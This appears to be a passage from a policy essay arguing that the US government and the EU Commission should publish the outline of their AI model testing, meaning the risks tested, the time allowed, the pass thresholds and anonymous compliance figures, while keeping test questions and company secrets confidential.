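Governments have good reasons to keep parts of their tests secret. A detailed description of how officials got a model to break into a power company's network would help anyone who wanted to do the same. Published test questions would leak into training data. Companies may also share more if they know that competitors and journalists will not read it, which matters a great deal when sharing is voluntary.

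These reasons apply to the test questions and the companies' secrets, but they don't justify hiding the whole framework. An exam board keeps its questions secret until the exam but publishes the syllabus and the pass mark. The US government could similarly publish which dangers it tests for, how long the tests take, what result would lead it to object, and what happens if it objects.

Without this information, outsiders can't tell a demanding review from a formality. A developer could truthfully announce that the government had tested its model even if the testers found serious problems or ran out of time. Competing developers can't check whether officials hold them to the same standard. Other evaluators can't learn from the method or point out its mistakes, and even careful measures can have many, as outsiders and later reviews found with METR's time horizon.

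The EU publishes its rules but keeps much of the evidence private. Outsiders do not know which companies received which questions in August, or how they replied. The Commission has reason to protect trade secrets and details of unfixed security flaws. It could still publish anonymous figures on how many companies use outside evaluators, how long those evaluators get with each model, and how many incidents the companies reported. Those figures would add little commercial risk for most companies and would let the public see whether practice was improving from year to year.
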